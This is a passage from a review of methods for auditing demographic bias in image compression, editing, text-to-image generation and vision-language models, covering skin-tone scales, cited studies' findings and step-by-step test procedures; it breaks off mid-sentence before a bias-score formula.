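The same precaution applies to other measuring tools. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) first ran its face-similarity score on unedited photographs to confirm that the score itself didn't favour any group.

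### Skin-tone scales

Many auditors measure skin colour instead of race because it is closer to what a picture shows. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reviews the main skin colour scales.

| Scale | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | Six types, from skin that always burns to skin that never does | Began as four types for white people's response to ultraviolet light, and people often assign the wrong type |
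| Monk | Ten tones, meant to cover more communities | Common face datasets contain few of the darker tones |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) | An angle calculated from lightness and yellowness | Agrees poorly with experts' labels |
| Lightness and hue | How light the skin is, and whether it is redder or yellower | Records colour as it appears in the photograph, so lighting affects it |

The last two use a standard colour system in which L* is lightness from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The formulas are:

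ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

A common rule counts skin with an ITA above 28° as light. Under this rule, two faces with the same lightness, L* = 60, can be classified differently. A face with a b* of 15 has an ITA of 34° and counts as light, while a yellower face with a b* of 20 has an ITA of 27° and counts as dark, even though it is no darker.

The choice of skin-tone scale can change an audit's result. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) compared the individual typology angle (ITA) with lightness and hue on a system that reads facial expressions, and concluded that ITA may miss disparities that affect darker-skinned people. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried ITA on FairFace, found the estimates inconsistent, and went back to race labels.

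Measuring skin hue can also reveal a shift that measuring tone alone misses. Thong and colleagues found that 66% of faces in FFHQ, the Flickr collection, have light skin and 82% have reddish skin. In the output of a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, the shares were 65% and 83%. Only 5% of the generated faces had skin that was both dark and yellowish.

Balancing a dataset by race doesn't balance it by skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a new classifier to rate faces from several popular datasets on the Monk scale. None of the datasets had a significant share of tones 6 to 10, the darker half. FairFace had a reasonable number of faces in tones 3 to 5 but was far from an even 10% per tone. An audit that uses 200 faces per race can therefore include hardly any very dark-skinned people.

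### Nine compression programs

Skin tone was decisive in a related audit, *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine neural compression models. These models reduce a picture to very few bits and use a trained network to rebuild it. The task resembles enlarging a small photograph, because the network must supply whatever the bits don't record. At the lowest setting that human raters saw, a 64×64 face took up about ten bytes.

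The researchers trained the models on CelebA and tested them on photographs labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. PSNR and SSIM, standard measures of pixel and structural accuracy, were nearly identical for all four groups at every setting. LPIPS was slightly worse for African faces, but the difference was too small to reflect how much lighter the researchers saw African people's skin become in the pictures as the number of bits fell.

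The researchers then trained classifiers for six visible traits, including Fitzpatrick skin type, eye shape and hair type, and compared their accuracy between groups. At low settings, accuracy on skin type dropped sharply for African faces but stayed fairly steady for the others. Accuracy on eye shape fell most for Asian faces. The diffusion models had the largest gap for skin type and the smallest for eye shape, while the one GAN-based model showed the reverse, so an audit of only one of these traits would have ranked the models in the wrong order for the other.

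A skin type label counted as correct if it was common in the person's racial group. Types 5 and 6 are both common among the African faces, so lightening from type 6 to type 5 did not count as an error. The accuracy figures may therefore understate the lightening.

### What people saw

To check whether the pictures had really changed, the researchers recruited 100 people to label the skin types of 60 original African faces and another 100 to label the compressed versions. All participants first practised with examples of the six skin types. Those who saw the compressed faces were 32% worse at recognising the original skin type and tended to see the faces as lighter.

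The classifier's accuracy fell even further, so the classifier itself caused some of the errors. The researchers tested one explanation by blurring original photographs without compressing them. Blur alone led the skin-type classifier to assign many of the darkest faces to type 3. More than 30% of African faces moved to a type that is rare in their group, compared with at most 6% in the other groups.

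Auditors can use the same control for any blurry completions by running the classifier on blurred originals. If the labels shift as much as they do for the program's output, classifier error may explain the whole shift. In this case, based on the human labels, the compression models had also lightened people's skin, though by less than the classifier's labels implied.

Two details limit how precisely anyone can divide the blame. The paper says in one place that a single classifier served all compression settings, and in another that separate classifiers were trained on the compressed pictures from each setting. The difference matters because a classifier trained on blurry pictures should be less easily misled by blur. People's judgments are also an imperfect standard because raters' backgrounds influence how they label skin, as Thong and colleagues point out.

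### Why racial balance was not enough

Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two racially balanced training sets, FaceARG and FairFace. Training on FaceARG reduced the gap in skin-type accuracy at medium settings, but the gap still grew as the number of bits fell, and the benefit disappeared at the lowest settings. Training on FairFace did not reduce the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers suggest that FairFace's varied poses make faces harder to rebuild, and that it represents skin types unevenly within each racial group.

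To test the second idea, they trained on African faces only. This helped one model but made little difference to the others, so competition from other racial groups could not be the whole cause. Of the African faces in their test set, 58% had skin type 5 and 39% had type 6. If the training faces had a similar mix, a model could still do better overall by making the darkest faces look more like the lighter majority.

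They then trained one model only on African faces with skin type 6. It rebuilt dark skin much more accurately, although the classifier still put 30% of the type 6 faces in type 3. This supports the explanation, but part of the gain may come from a closer match between the training and test photographs, which came from the same collection here but not in the African-only experiment.

UnfairFace found that balanced training greatly reduced race errors for three of the five methods. In the compression study, balanced training often failed to preserve skin type. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a completion can stay in the right racial category while the skin becomes lighter. An auditor who finds that balanced training has fixed the race errors therefore still has to measure skin tone within each group.

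### Newer programs

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, use face-recognition systems to test whether a completion still looks like the same person, which neither of the previous studies does. They compressed face images to 1,024 or 512 bytes, for uses such as barcodes on identity documents, and measured how often a recognition system then made mistakes. They work for Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, and their benchmark includes their own compression program.

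At 1,024 bytes, the older format JPEG 2000 widened the gap in error rates between skin-tone groups by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, while no other program added more than 1.7 points. The choice of program mattered much more at 512 bytes. On one dataset, ordinary JPEG had gaps between ethnic groups of 8.3 to 12.3 points, compared with about half a point for the company's own program. Errors did not rise steadily from lighter to darker skin, so the researchers do not claim that darker skin itself was the cause.

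JPEG and JPEG 2000 contain no model of what faces look like, so these gaps between groups cannot come from a learned prior. Losing detail can by itself make some groups harder for a recognition system to identify. An auditor can separate this effect from that of a super-resolution model's prior by running the same test on a plain enlargement, which adds no learned detail.

The audit of eleven face restorers by Ohayon and colleagues remains one of the few that compare demographic groups. *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (2026) covers ten restorers, including DiffBIR and SUPIR, and scores them at different face sizes. All ten did worse on small faces than on large ones, and DiffBIR's overall score fell from 3.00 to 2.22. If one group tends to appear further from an operator's camera, its members will get worse results even from a program with no demographic skew, so the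 auditor should compare groups at the same face size.

Skewed completions also appear in recent diffusion systems built for other purposes. *FLUID* (2025) replaces faces in photographs to hide people's identities, using a model trained on celebrity portraits. Its developers report that it sometimes gave people from minorities stereotypically White features. It also gave infants adult features, a fault that testing only on adults would not reveal.

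## Auditing inpainting, photo editing and image prompts

Shrinking a photograph to 16×16 pixels keeps a little information about every part of it, whereas masking removes some pixels entirely and leaves the rest unchanged. An auditor can therefore mask one thing, such as a person's clothes, and keep everything else fixed. Filling the same gap many times shows what the model tends to put there, and comparing the results across groups of people shows whether the visible face affects what the model generates.

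### Cropped portraits and iGPT

An early test of this kind used iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that predicts a picture pixel by pixel. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, took ten artificial portraits, five of women and five of men, and cropped them below the neck. iGPT then completed each portrait eight times.

Of the 40 completions for women, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 3 (7.5%) showed a bare chest or low-cut top, and 17 (42.5%) showed a suit or other work clothes.

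Steed and Caliskan call this a qualitative case study, and the small number of faces limits what it can establish. All 21 revealing outfits could have come from three of the five women, in which case anything else those three had in common, such as hairstyle or lighting, could explain the result. Testing more faces, rather than generating more completions of the same ten, would solve this problem.

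The test also doesn't show whether iGPT exaggerated patterns in its training data. The model learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, mostly from Flickr. Steed and Caliskan suggest that the completions reflect the sexualised portrayal of women online, but they report no count of what the women in ImageNet wear.

Most of their paper looks for bias inside models, for example by testing whether the numbers that represent pictures of men are closer to those for offices than to those for homes. On such tests, the features that iGPT uses to predict pixels showed very little significant bias. Its completions were skewed anyway, so an auditor who finds little bias in a model's internal features still has to examine its output.

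### A black-haired woman with blond hair

The method that fills the gap can matter as much as the model behind it. In *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid half of a portrait of a woman with black hair. A method called Blended kept filling in the hidden half with blond hair. They connect this to the model's training data, CelebA-HQ, in which blond hair is associated with women.

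Blended is a replacement method. At each denoising step, the model removes a little noise from the whole picture, and the program then overwrites the visible area with the real pixels plus a matching amount of noise. The real pixels affect the hidden area only through the model's next denoising step, so the learned prior influences that area more than it should.

The researchers' own method, CoPaint, predicts the finished picture at each step and measures how much the visible part differs from the real pixels. It then adjusts the whole noisy picture, including the hidden half, to reduce that difference. In the example, it completed the woman's hair in black.

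One portrait is not enough to establish how often this happens, but the explanation suggests a check for auditors: when the visible half of a face determines a trait, such as hair colour, a mismatch in the hidden half points to the method as the cause. In another of the researchers' examples, DDRM, which also works by replacement, gave the two halves of a face different skin tones.

A fill that matches the visible part better does not guarantee that traits the visible part leaves open will appear in the right proportions. CoPaint searches for a highly probable picture at each step instead of sampling from the posterior, so it could still exaggerate a majority, for example in the clothes it adds below a cropped portrait.

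Zhang and colleagues tested several methods with seven masks on 100 celebrity portraits. The table gives LPIPS scores for four of the masks. LPIPS measures visible difference from the original, and lower is better. The CoPaint column is for a version that repeats some denoising steps.

| What the mask leaves visible | Blended | Diffusion Posterior Sampling | CoPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except some lettering | 0.011 | 0.152 | 0.006 |
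| Pixels spread evenly over the picture | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.028 |
| Half the picture | 0.228 | 0.261 | 0.180 |
| Only the middle | 0.557 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

Diffusion Posterior Sampling scored best of all the methods when only the middle was visible, and worst when the mask was lettering. An audit that tests only one mask could therefore recommend the wrong method for another. The position of the gap also matters. CoPaint did much better when scattered pixels were visible than when half the picture was, because scattered pixels give some information about every part of the face.

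### Setting up a masked-region test

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose many photographs from each group, with similar poses, lighting and backgrounds. Real photographs have the advantage that the auditor knows what was behind the mask.
2. Prepare several masks, such as one over the clothes, one over the hair and one over half the face. Place each in the same position relative to the face in every photograph.
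3. Fill each gap at least 20 times from different random starts, and check that the visible pixels have not changed.
4. Have people label the filled area without seeing the face, so that their expectations about men and women don't affect the labels.
5. Calculate the result for each photograph first, then average over the photographs in each group. Otherwise one unusual photograph can look like a pattern.
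6. Put a different face into the same photograph and repeat the test. If the clothes change with the face while the background stays the same, the face is responsible.

An auditor who has the original images can also tell whether the model is skewed or inferring correctly. If 10% of the women in the test photographs wore low-cut tops and the model draws them on 50%, its prior doesn't match the people in the test.

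### Editing a portrait with an instruction

An instruction such as "make this person look like a doctor" comes without a mask marking which part of the image to change, but an auditor can compare the edited photograph with the original. The instruction does not call for a change in skin colour, so the auditor can check whether the model made one without deciding what share of doctors should have dark skin.

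Wang, Wan and colleagues built an audit on this idea in *New Job, New Gender?* (2024). They chose 54 photographs, three for each combination of three races, two genders and three age groups, and had six image models edit each one with 228 prompts about jobs, objects, activities and personality. Ten people first rated the prompts so that the researchers could remove any that implied a race, gender or age. A change from male to female scored +1 and the reverse scored −1. The average score gives the direction of a bias, but equal numbers of changes each way cancel out, so an auditor should report both counts.

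A newer audit, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), also checks for edits that the model leaves out. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups, and paired each portrait with the same 20 instructions. Ten described jobs, from chief executive to cleaner, and ten described disability, ageing or hardship. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Three editors with publicly available weights (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) processed each pairing of portrait and instruction once, producing 5,040 pictures in total.

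Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, rated each picture against its original on scales from 1 to 5. Skin was lighter in 62–71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

A smaller share of people appeared to change race altogether. The table gives the percentage of pictures that scored 3 or more for race change, where 3 means that some features had changed ambiguously.

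| Person in the original | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

White people had the lowest rate with every editor, but a different group had the highest rate each time, so an operator cannot assume that a problem measured in one editor will affect the same people in another.

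Step1X-Edit made little or none of the requested edit in 21.6% of its pictures, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. For example, when asked to show an Indian woman as a wheelchair user, one editor returned almost the same photograph. A failed edit like this also leaves the person's race unchanged, so an auditor has to report failed edits alongside changes in appearance.

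The 84 portraits are enough to diagnose a fault, but not to establish how common it is. The set includes only 12 people of each race, and the researchers ran each instruction once per portrait. They say the rates are not estimates for the wider population.

### How much lighter the faces became

Human raters saw skin lighten only about a third as much, on average, as the AI models' ratings indicated. Thirty paid raters assessed 500 of the edited pictures, with three raters per picture. On the skin-tone scale, 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter. The raters' averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI models' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. The raters did confirm that the shift differed between racial groups.

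Part of the gap may come from the way Seo and colleagues combined the two AI scores. When the scores differed by one point, they averaged them and rounded up. A picture scored 3 (no change) by one model and 4 (slight lightening) by the other got a 4 and counted as lighter, while a picture scored 2 (slight darkening) and 3 got a 3 and counted as unchanged. This rule inflates the lightening rate, but it applied to every group, so it does not obviously explain the difference between Black and White people.

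The AI models' instructions also included the race of the person in each original, which could have influenced the models' scores. An auditor can avoid both problems by withholding the race label and keeping half points.

Even a genuine increase in brightness may come from the lighting. A request for a chief executive may produce a bright studio portrait, which could help explain why 44% of the White people became lighter too. An instruction that doesn't concern the person, such as changing the colour of the wall, is a useful control. Any lightening that still occurs comes from the editing process rather than an association with the job.

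In a separate test, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit produced people of the stereotypical gender for 84% and 86% of prompts about occupations. But most of those prompts contained "he", "she" or a related pronoun, and the pronoun usually matched the stereotype, as when the chief thanked the nurse "because she gave excellent care". These figures therefore don't measure what the models do when a prompt leaves gender open.

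### Describing the person in the instruction

Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. An AI model describes the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features of the person in the original photograph. They put this description, for example "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones", before the editing instruction. The description doesn't name a race, because a racial label might introduce its own stereotypes.

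They tested the remedy on a sample of 500 cases and report detailed results for FLUX.2-dev. The race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people, whose faces had seldom changed race without the remedy.

The direction of the reductions is plausible, but their sizes cannot all be right if they describe the whole sample. The reductions for the seven groups average 0.87 points, but FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The published reductions in gender change have the same problem. The researchers may have calculated them only for portraits that had already changed, but they don't say so.

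The remedy also lowered the score for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points on average, so some of the improvement may have come from the editor changing less. An auditor can test this by comparing pictures in which the edit succeeded equally well with and without the description. One model should write the descriptions and a different one should score the results. Here Gemini 3.0 Flash did both, so it could have missed the same feature in both tasks.

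Seo and colleagues conclude that developers should make image editors preserve a person's appearance by default. Otherwise, the people whose faces change most have to write the longest instructions.

### Prompts about nobody in particular

A text prompt such as "a person" has no visible part to hold fixed, so the auditor has to control the wording.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested four such prompts on the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026, generating 400 pictures per prompt with each model. A face classifier labelled about 96% of the people from each model White. It labelled none of the faces from Gemini Black, and 38 out of 1,600 from GPT Image.

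The two models differed sharply on gender. The table gives the share of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tried only "someone" would conclude that GPT Image favours women. Pooling the models would be just as misleading, because women make up 61.5% of all the pictures but 94% of one model's and 29% of the other's.

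*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, including GPT Image 1.5 and a newer Gemini model, for scenes such as a car accident or a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt didn't describe anyone's appearance, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. Medium skin tones were the most common in both roles, and fewer than 7% of people in either role had dark skin.

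One study found almost only White people and the other found mostly medium skin tones, but much of the difference could come from the measures. Tang and colleagues counted tones 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale as medium. Balestri also measured skin tone on a ten-point scale, and Gemini's average was between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt. A race classifier can therefore label a face White even if its skin tone is medium. Balestri notes that blush and other make-up on the generated women may have made their skin measure darker.

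Tang and colleagues also generated matching scenes without an emergency. In those scenes, the men's share was on average about 12 percentage points closer to half across the two roles. The emergency made the models more likely to show men, so an auditor should test the kinds of scene users will request as well as plain portraits.

In another test, the prompts specified the bystander's gender but not what the bystander did. Men helped in 61.5% of the pictures and women in 55.6%. An audit that counted only men and women would have missed this difference.

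### Rare combinations and weak hints

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* generated 1,000 faces with each of eight open models, using a neutral prompt. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA. Three models produced more than 80% White faces, while Hunyuan-DiT produced about 90% Asian faces. Four of the models never produced a young Black woman.

Some of those gaps follow from the totals, since a model that makes no Black faces can't make young Black women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* multiplies the separate shares to detect a gap specific to the combination. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, 97.4% of the faces were young, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If these traits were independent, about 23 faces in 1,000 would show young Black women, but the model produced 6.

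By the same calculation, Wan2.1 should have produced about 93 young Black women, given its own shares of young, female and Black faces. It produced 64, which is more than the 53 expected from the paper's world population figures, so a comparison with those figures alone would miss the shortfall. FLUX-Schnell and Qwen-Image fell short by only six and four faces, which could easily be chance.

An auditor can also put a demographic hint in the prompt and check whether the pictures reflect it. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used prompts that mentioned a place, an occupation or a surname, with 50 examples of each. Public statistics give the racial mix for each hint, so the auditor can compare the pictures with a stated target. Of the three models tested, Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people the most,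 and its skin tones were lighter and more alike. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones but was furthest from the census figures overall, so a model can produce varied faces and still respond badly to the information in a prompt.

Repeating an audit at each guidance setting that people use soon takes a lot of computation. With 20 prompts, five settings and 100 repeats, an auditor has to generate 10,000 pictures per model. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes reducing this work by training a second model on the denoising process to estimate how the mix of people would change with the guidance. An operator who relies on such estimates should still check a few settings with full runs.

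### Headscarves, weddings and the language of the prompt

An audit that compares only race and gender labels can miss the loss of a bindi or headscarf. The programs for enlarging face images that Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested often removed such items, and photo editors can too. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, an instruction to make a Middle Eastern woman look like a fashion model also led the editor to remove cultural markers and lighten her hair. Their remedy could protect some of these details, since its description of one Black woman mentioned her colourful headwrap.

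These are individual examples, so they don't give a rate. To measure one, an auditor needs photographs of people with and without the item. Suppose 40 women wear a bindi and another 40 from the same group don't. The auditor counts how many of the first 40 lose the bindi and how many of the second 40 gain one. Both counts are necessary because a model that puts a bindi on every Indian woman would never remove one.

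A mask makes the test more precise. If it hides most of a headscarf but leaves an edge visible, that edge is evidence that the scarf continues. If it hides the whole scarf, bare hair may be a reasonable completion, and how often the model generates it reveals the model's prior.

Auditors need a similar test for clothes, buildings, food and ceremonies, using prompts that name no country. An auditor could request 100 pictures each of "a wedding", "a family home", "breakfast" and "people praying", and ask raters from several regions which traditions they recognise. The raters should be able to answer "none" or "several", because a white dress or a concrete house is not specific to one country. The auditor can then compare the share of pictures showing each tradition with the operator's stated target.

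An auditor can also request "a wedding in India" and "a wedding in Nigeria". If the model produces convincing pictures for these prompts but never shows such weddings when no country is named, it can depict the tradition but gives it a low prior. If the pictures are poor or all look alike even with the country named, showing the tradition more often by default will only spread the stereotype.

The language of the prompt may also matter, sometimes in unexpected ways. When *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* repeated its neutral prompt in Chinese, three of the four Chinese models produced a larger share of White faces than they had in English. In the fourth, Kolors, the share of women fell from 46% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt did not mention gender. An operator serving users in several languages therefore has to test each one, because even an accurate translation of a prompt can produce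 a different mix of people.

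## Auditing models that interpret images and speech

Given a picture and a question, a vision-language model completes the input with a text answer. That answer may describe something the picture does not show, just as a speech recogniser may transcribe words that nobody spoke. These errors are easy to miss because the reader has often not seen the picture or heard the recording.

### How likely words replace missing evidence

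Both kinds of model generate text one piece at a time, and each piece has to follow plausibly from the words before it. If the picture or recording provides little evidence, the learned prior determines most of the text.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. When the question alone makes the answer predictable, a model that ignores the picture pays only a small extra penalty:

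extra penalty = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is the average uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the image V as well. Suppose 98% of the photographs that come with the question "What colour is this sign?" show a red sign. A model that ignores the photographs and always gives "red" a probability of 98% has an average log loss just 0.14 bits higher per question than a model that identifies colours perfectly. If half the signs were red and half were blue, ignoring the photographs would raise the loss by a full bit.

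Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing picture, so the model never learns what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that it then answers as if it had averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

The sum runs over all possible images, and the last factor is a learned prior. That prior will favour striking pictures if people mostly collect and ask about those.

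One experiment supports the explanation about training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, received extra training in which every question came with its correct picture. It treated blank or mismatched pictures as genuine evidence in 44.7% of cases before this training and 96.4% afterwards. The averaging formula remains a hypothesis about how the model behaves, since nobody has identified the calculation inside it.

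### Separating the prior from the evidence

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone does not show whether the model relied on the picture. An auditor can find out by asking the same question with the correct picture, with no picture, and with a picture that contradicts the usual answer. Suppose three models each answer "How many legs does this dog have?" 100 times under each condition. The table counts the replies of "four".

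| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog with four legs | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| No photograph | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Edited photograph of a dog with five legs | 85 | 5 | 85 |

The three models look equally good on ordinary photographs. But Model 1 gives nearly the same answer whatever the input, so most of that answer comes from its prior. Model 2 reads photographs well and would pass a test that only altered them, but it answers confidently when there is no photograph. Model 3 declines to answer without a photograph, so it would pass a test that only removed the picture, yet it usually reports four legs when a dog in the photograph has five.

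As in the test by Ma and colleagues, the shift in odds shows how much the picture affects a model's answer. When the edited photograph replaces the ordinary one, Model 2's odds in favour of "four" fall from 19:1 to 1:19, a 361-fold change. Model 1's odds fall from 19:1 to 17:3, a change of only about 3.4-fold.

### Inference and unsupported assertion

A model can reasonably infer details that a picture doesn't show. If a sofa hides a dog's hind legs, "it presumably has four legs" is a reasonable inference from what dogs are usually like. "I can see four legs" is unsupported even if the dog has four, because nobody could see them all in that picture. An auditor should therefore record whether the input supports a claim and whether the wording presents it as something visible, and score accuracy separately.

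An inference can cause harm even when it is carefully worded. If a picture shows two men outside a theatre and someone asks which of them wanted to buy drugs, a model might answer "Presumably the Black man." The answer is worded as a guess, but it rests on a stereotype and could hurt someone, which a wrong guess about a dog's legs seldom does.

### Removing the image

To test whether a model notices that it lacks evidence, an auditor can proceed as follows:

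1. Write questions that nobody should be able to answer without looking, and cover every kind of picture the system will receive.
2. Ask them with no image attached, using the system's normal instructions and without mentioning that the image is missing.
3. Repeat them with a black image, with a genuine image of the right kind from another case, and with an unrelated image.
4. Count the answers that describe the expected image without any sign of doubt. Count refusals and openly stated assumptions separately.
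5. Ask the questions with the correct images too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 such questions without images, ten in each of 20 categories. More than 60% of the time, on average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details they had not seen. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9% when they told it to answer directly. The models tested in *Mirage* date from 2025, so an operator using a newer one has to measure its rate.

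The invented details can also be skewed toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any, and repeated each request 200 times. Diseases, taken together, were more common among the answers than normal findings and refusals. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, an answer like this could cause a false alarm.

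The auditor should not tell the model that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the researchers told it to guess without the image than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes the model use fewer of the hidden clues in the questions. A test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark score comes from text alone.

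Four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy when they received no images. To get a stricter test, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of 1,042 questions in one microscopy set, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Some of that fall comes from the method, since a model that repeated its answers from the test without images would score zero on the remaining questions. The filtered scores are useful for comparing those three models, but they don't measure how well a model sees in general.

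Testing models with mismatched images can reveal problems that leaving the image out doesn't. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models black images, wrong images of the right kind, and unrelated images. The models treated these as valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images of the right kind, and 24% of the unrelated ones. Training the models to decline lowered the overall rates, but the trained models also refused some valid images.

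These rates are probably too high. They were counted using an AI judge, and when people checked a sample, they confirmed only about 60% of the answers it had flagged. An auditor who uses such a judge should have people review some of its judgments and correct the totals.

### Breaking a familiar pattern

For this test the auditor needs pairs of pictures that differ in one obvious detail, such as a dog with four legs and the same dog with five. The ordinary picture shows whether the model can do the task at all. The auditor sorts the answers about the altered picture into correct (five), familiar (four) and other. Many familiar answers suggest that the prior is overriding the picture, whereas a variety of wrong counts suggests that the model counts badly.

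Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of 91 birds and mammals. Five leading models of the time answered every question about ordinary pictures correctly, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly 2.12% of the time. Across seven tasks, which also included logos, flags and board games, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar pattern.

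A newer paper, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. It found a smaller but still large drop, although the results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the pictures and questions differ.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
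| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

When the models erred on altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures but lower than two open models on altered ones, so accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to which model to trust with unusual cases.

Auditors should test models on pictures with parts removed as well as pictures with parts added. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part missing, but for 22–36% of those with an extra part. A test that only added parts would be much too easy for a system that inspects products for missing components.

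Several results suggest that the models often detect the unusual detail but give it too little weight. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features inside vision-language models, and it got the leg counts right 95.26% of the time. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the results hardly changed, which suggests that recognising the animal in the picture was enough to trigger the familiar answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered.

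Most of these tests ran with the models' reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on for four of the models improved accuracy by only 3.8 points on average. A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove that it used the image. In an example from *BaseRSI* (2026), a model shown a three-legged bird reasoned that the animal is "a bird (rhea), which has two legs". A model shown a wolf from the test by Vo and colleagues answered "four" in all ten runs and listed the position of each leg.

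The wording of the question can make the test harsher. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reminded models of the usual fact before asking about the picture. GPT-5 answered correctly on 78.3% of ordinary pictures and 46.7% of altered ones. Because it got more than a fifth of the ordinary pictures wrong, its error rate on altered pictures does not measure the influence of the prior alone, so the paper reports the share of answers that match the usual fact separately from other errors. An auditor who wants to know how a system behaves in normal use should also leave out the reminder.

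### Asking what the picture cannot settle

When a picture doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model should indicate that, and if it names someone anyway, the choice reveals its prior. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published in 2022, applies this idea to text. It pairs a short story about two people with a question about which of them did something. In one version of the story the correct answer is "unknown", and another adds the information needed to answer.

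The auditor should ask about both roles and swap the positions of the two people. For example, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the model is asked in separate questions who was the secretary and who was the board chair. A model that names the woman as secretary and the man as chair follows the stereotype both times. But it names each person once, so an auditor who counted only how often it chose the woman would see an even split.

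In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) adapted 12,640 BBQ scenarios into pictures and tested 23 open models. On average, the models chose "unknown" 29 percentage points less often with pictures than with text. InternVL3.5-38B dropped the most, from 90.9% to 38.4%. When the models named a person in the picture-only tests, their answers matched the stereotype 72.5% of the time.

Poor vision did not explain why "unknown" answers were so rare. LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly identified which person had the relevant trait, such as looking older or wealthier, 92.6% of the time. Yet it chose "unknown" for only 8.0% of the ambiguous questions (6.6% in another of the paper's tables).

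BBQ also has a bias score for ambiguous questions, which *MASCRDM* (2026) gives as:

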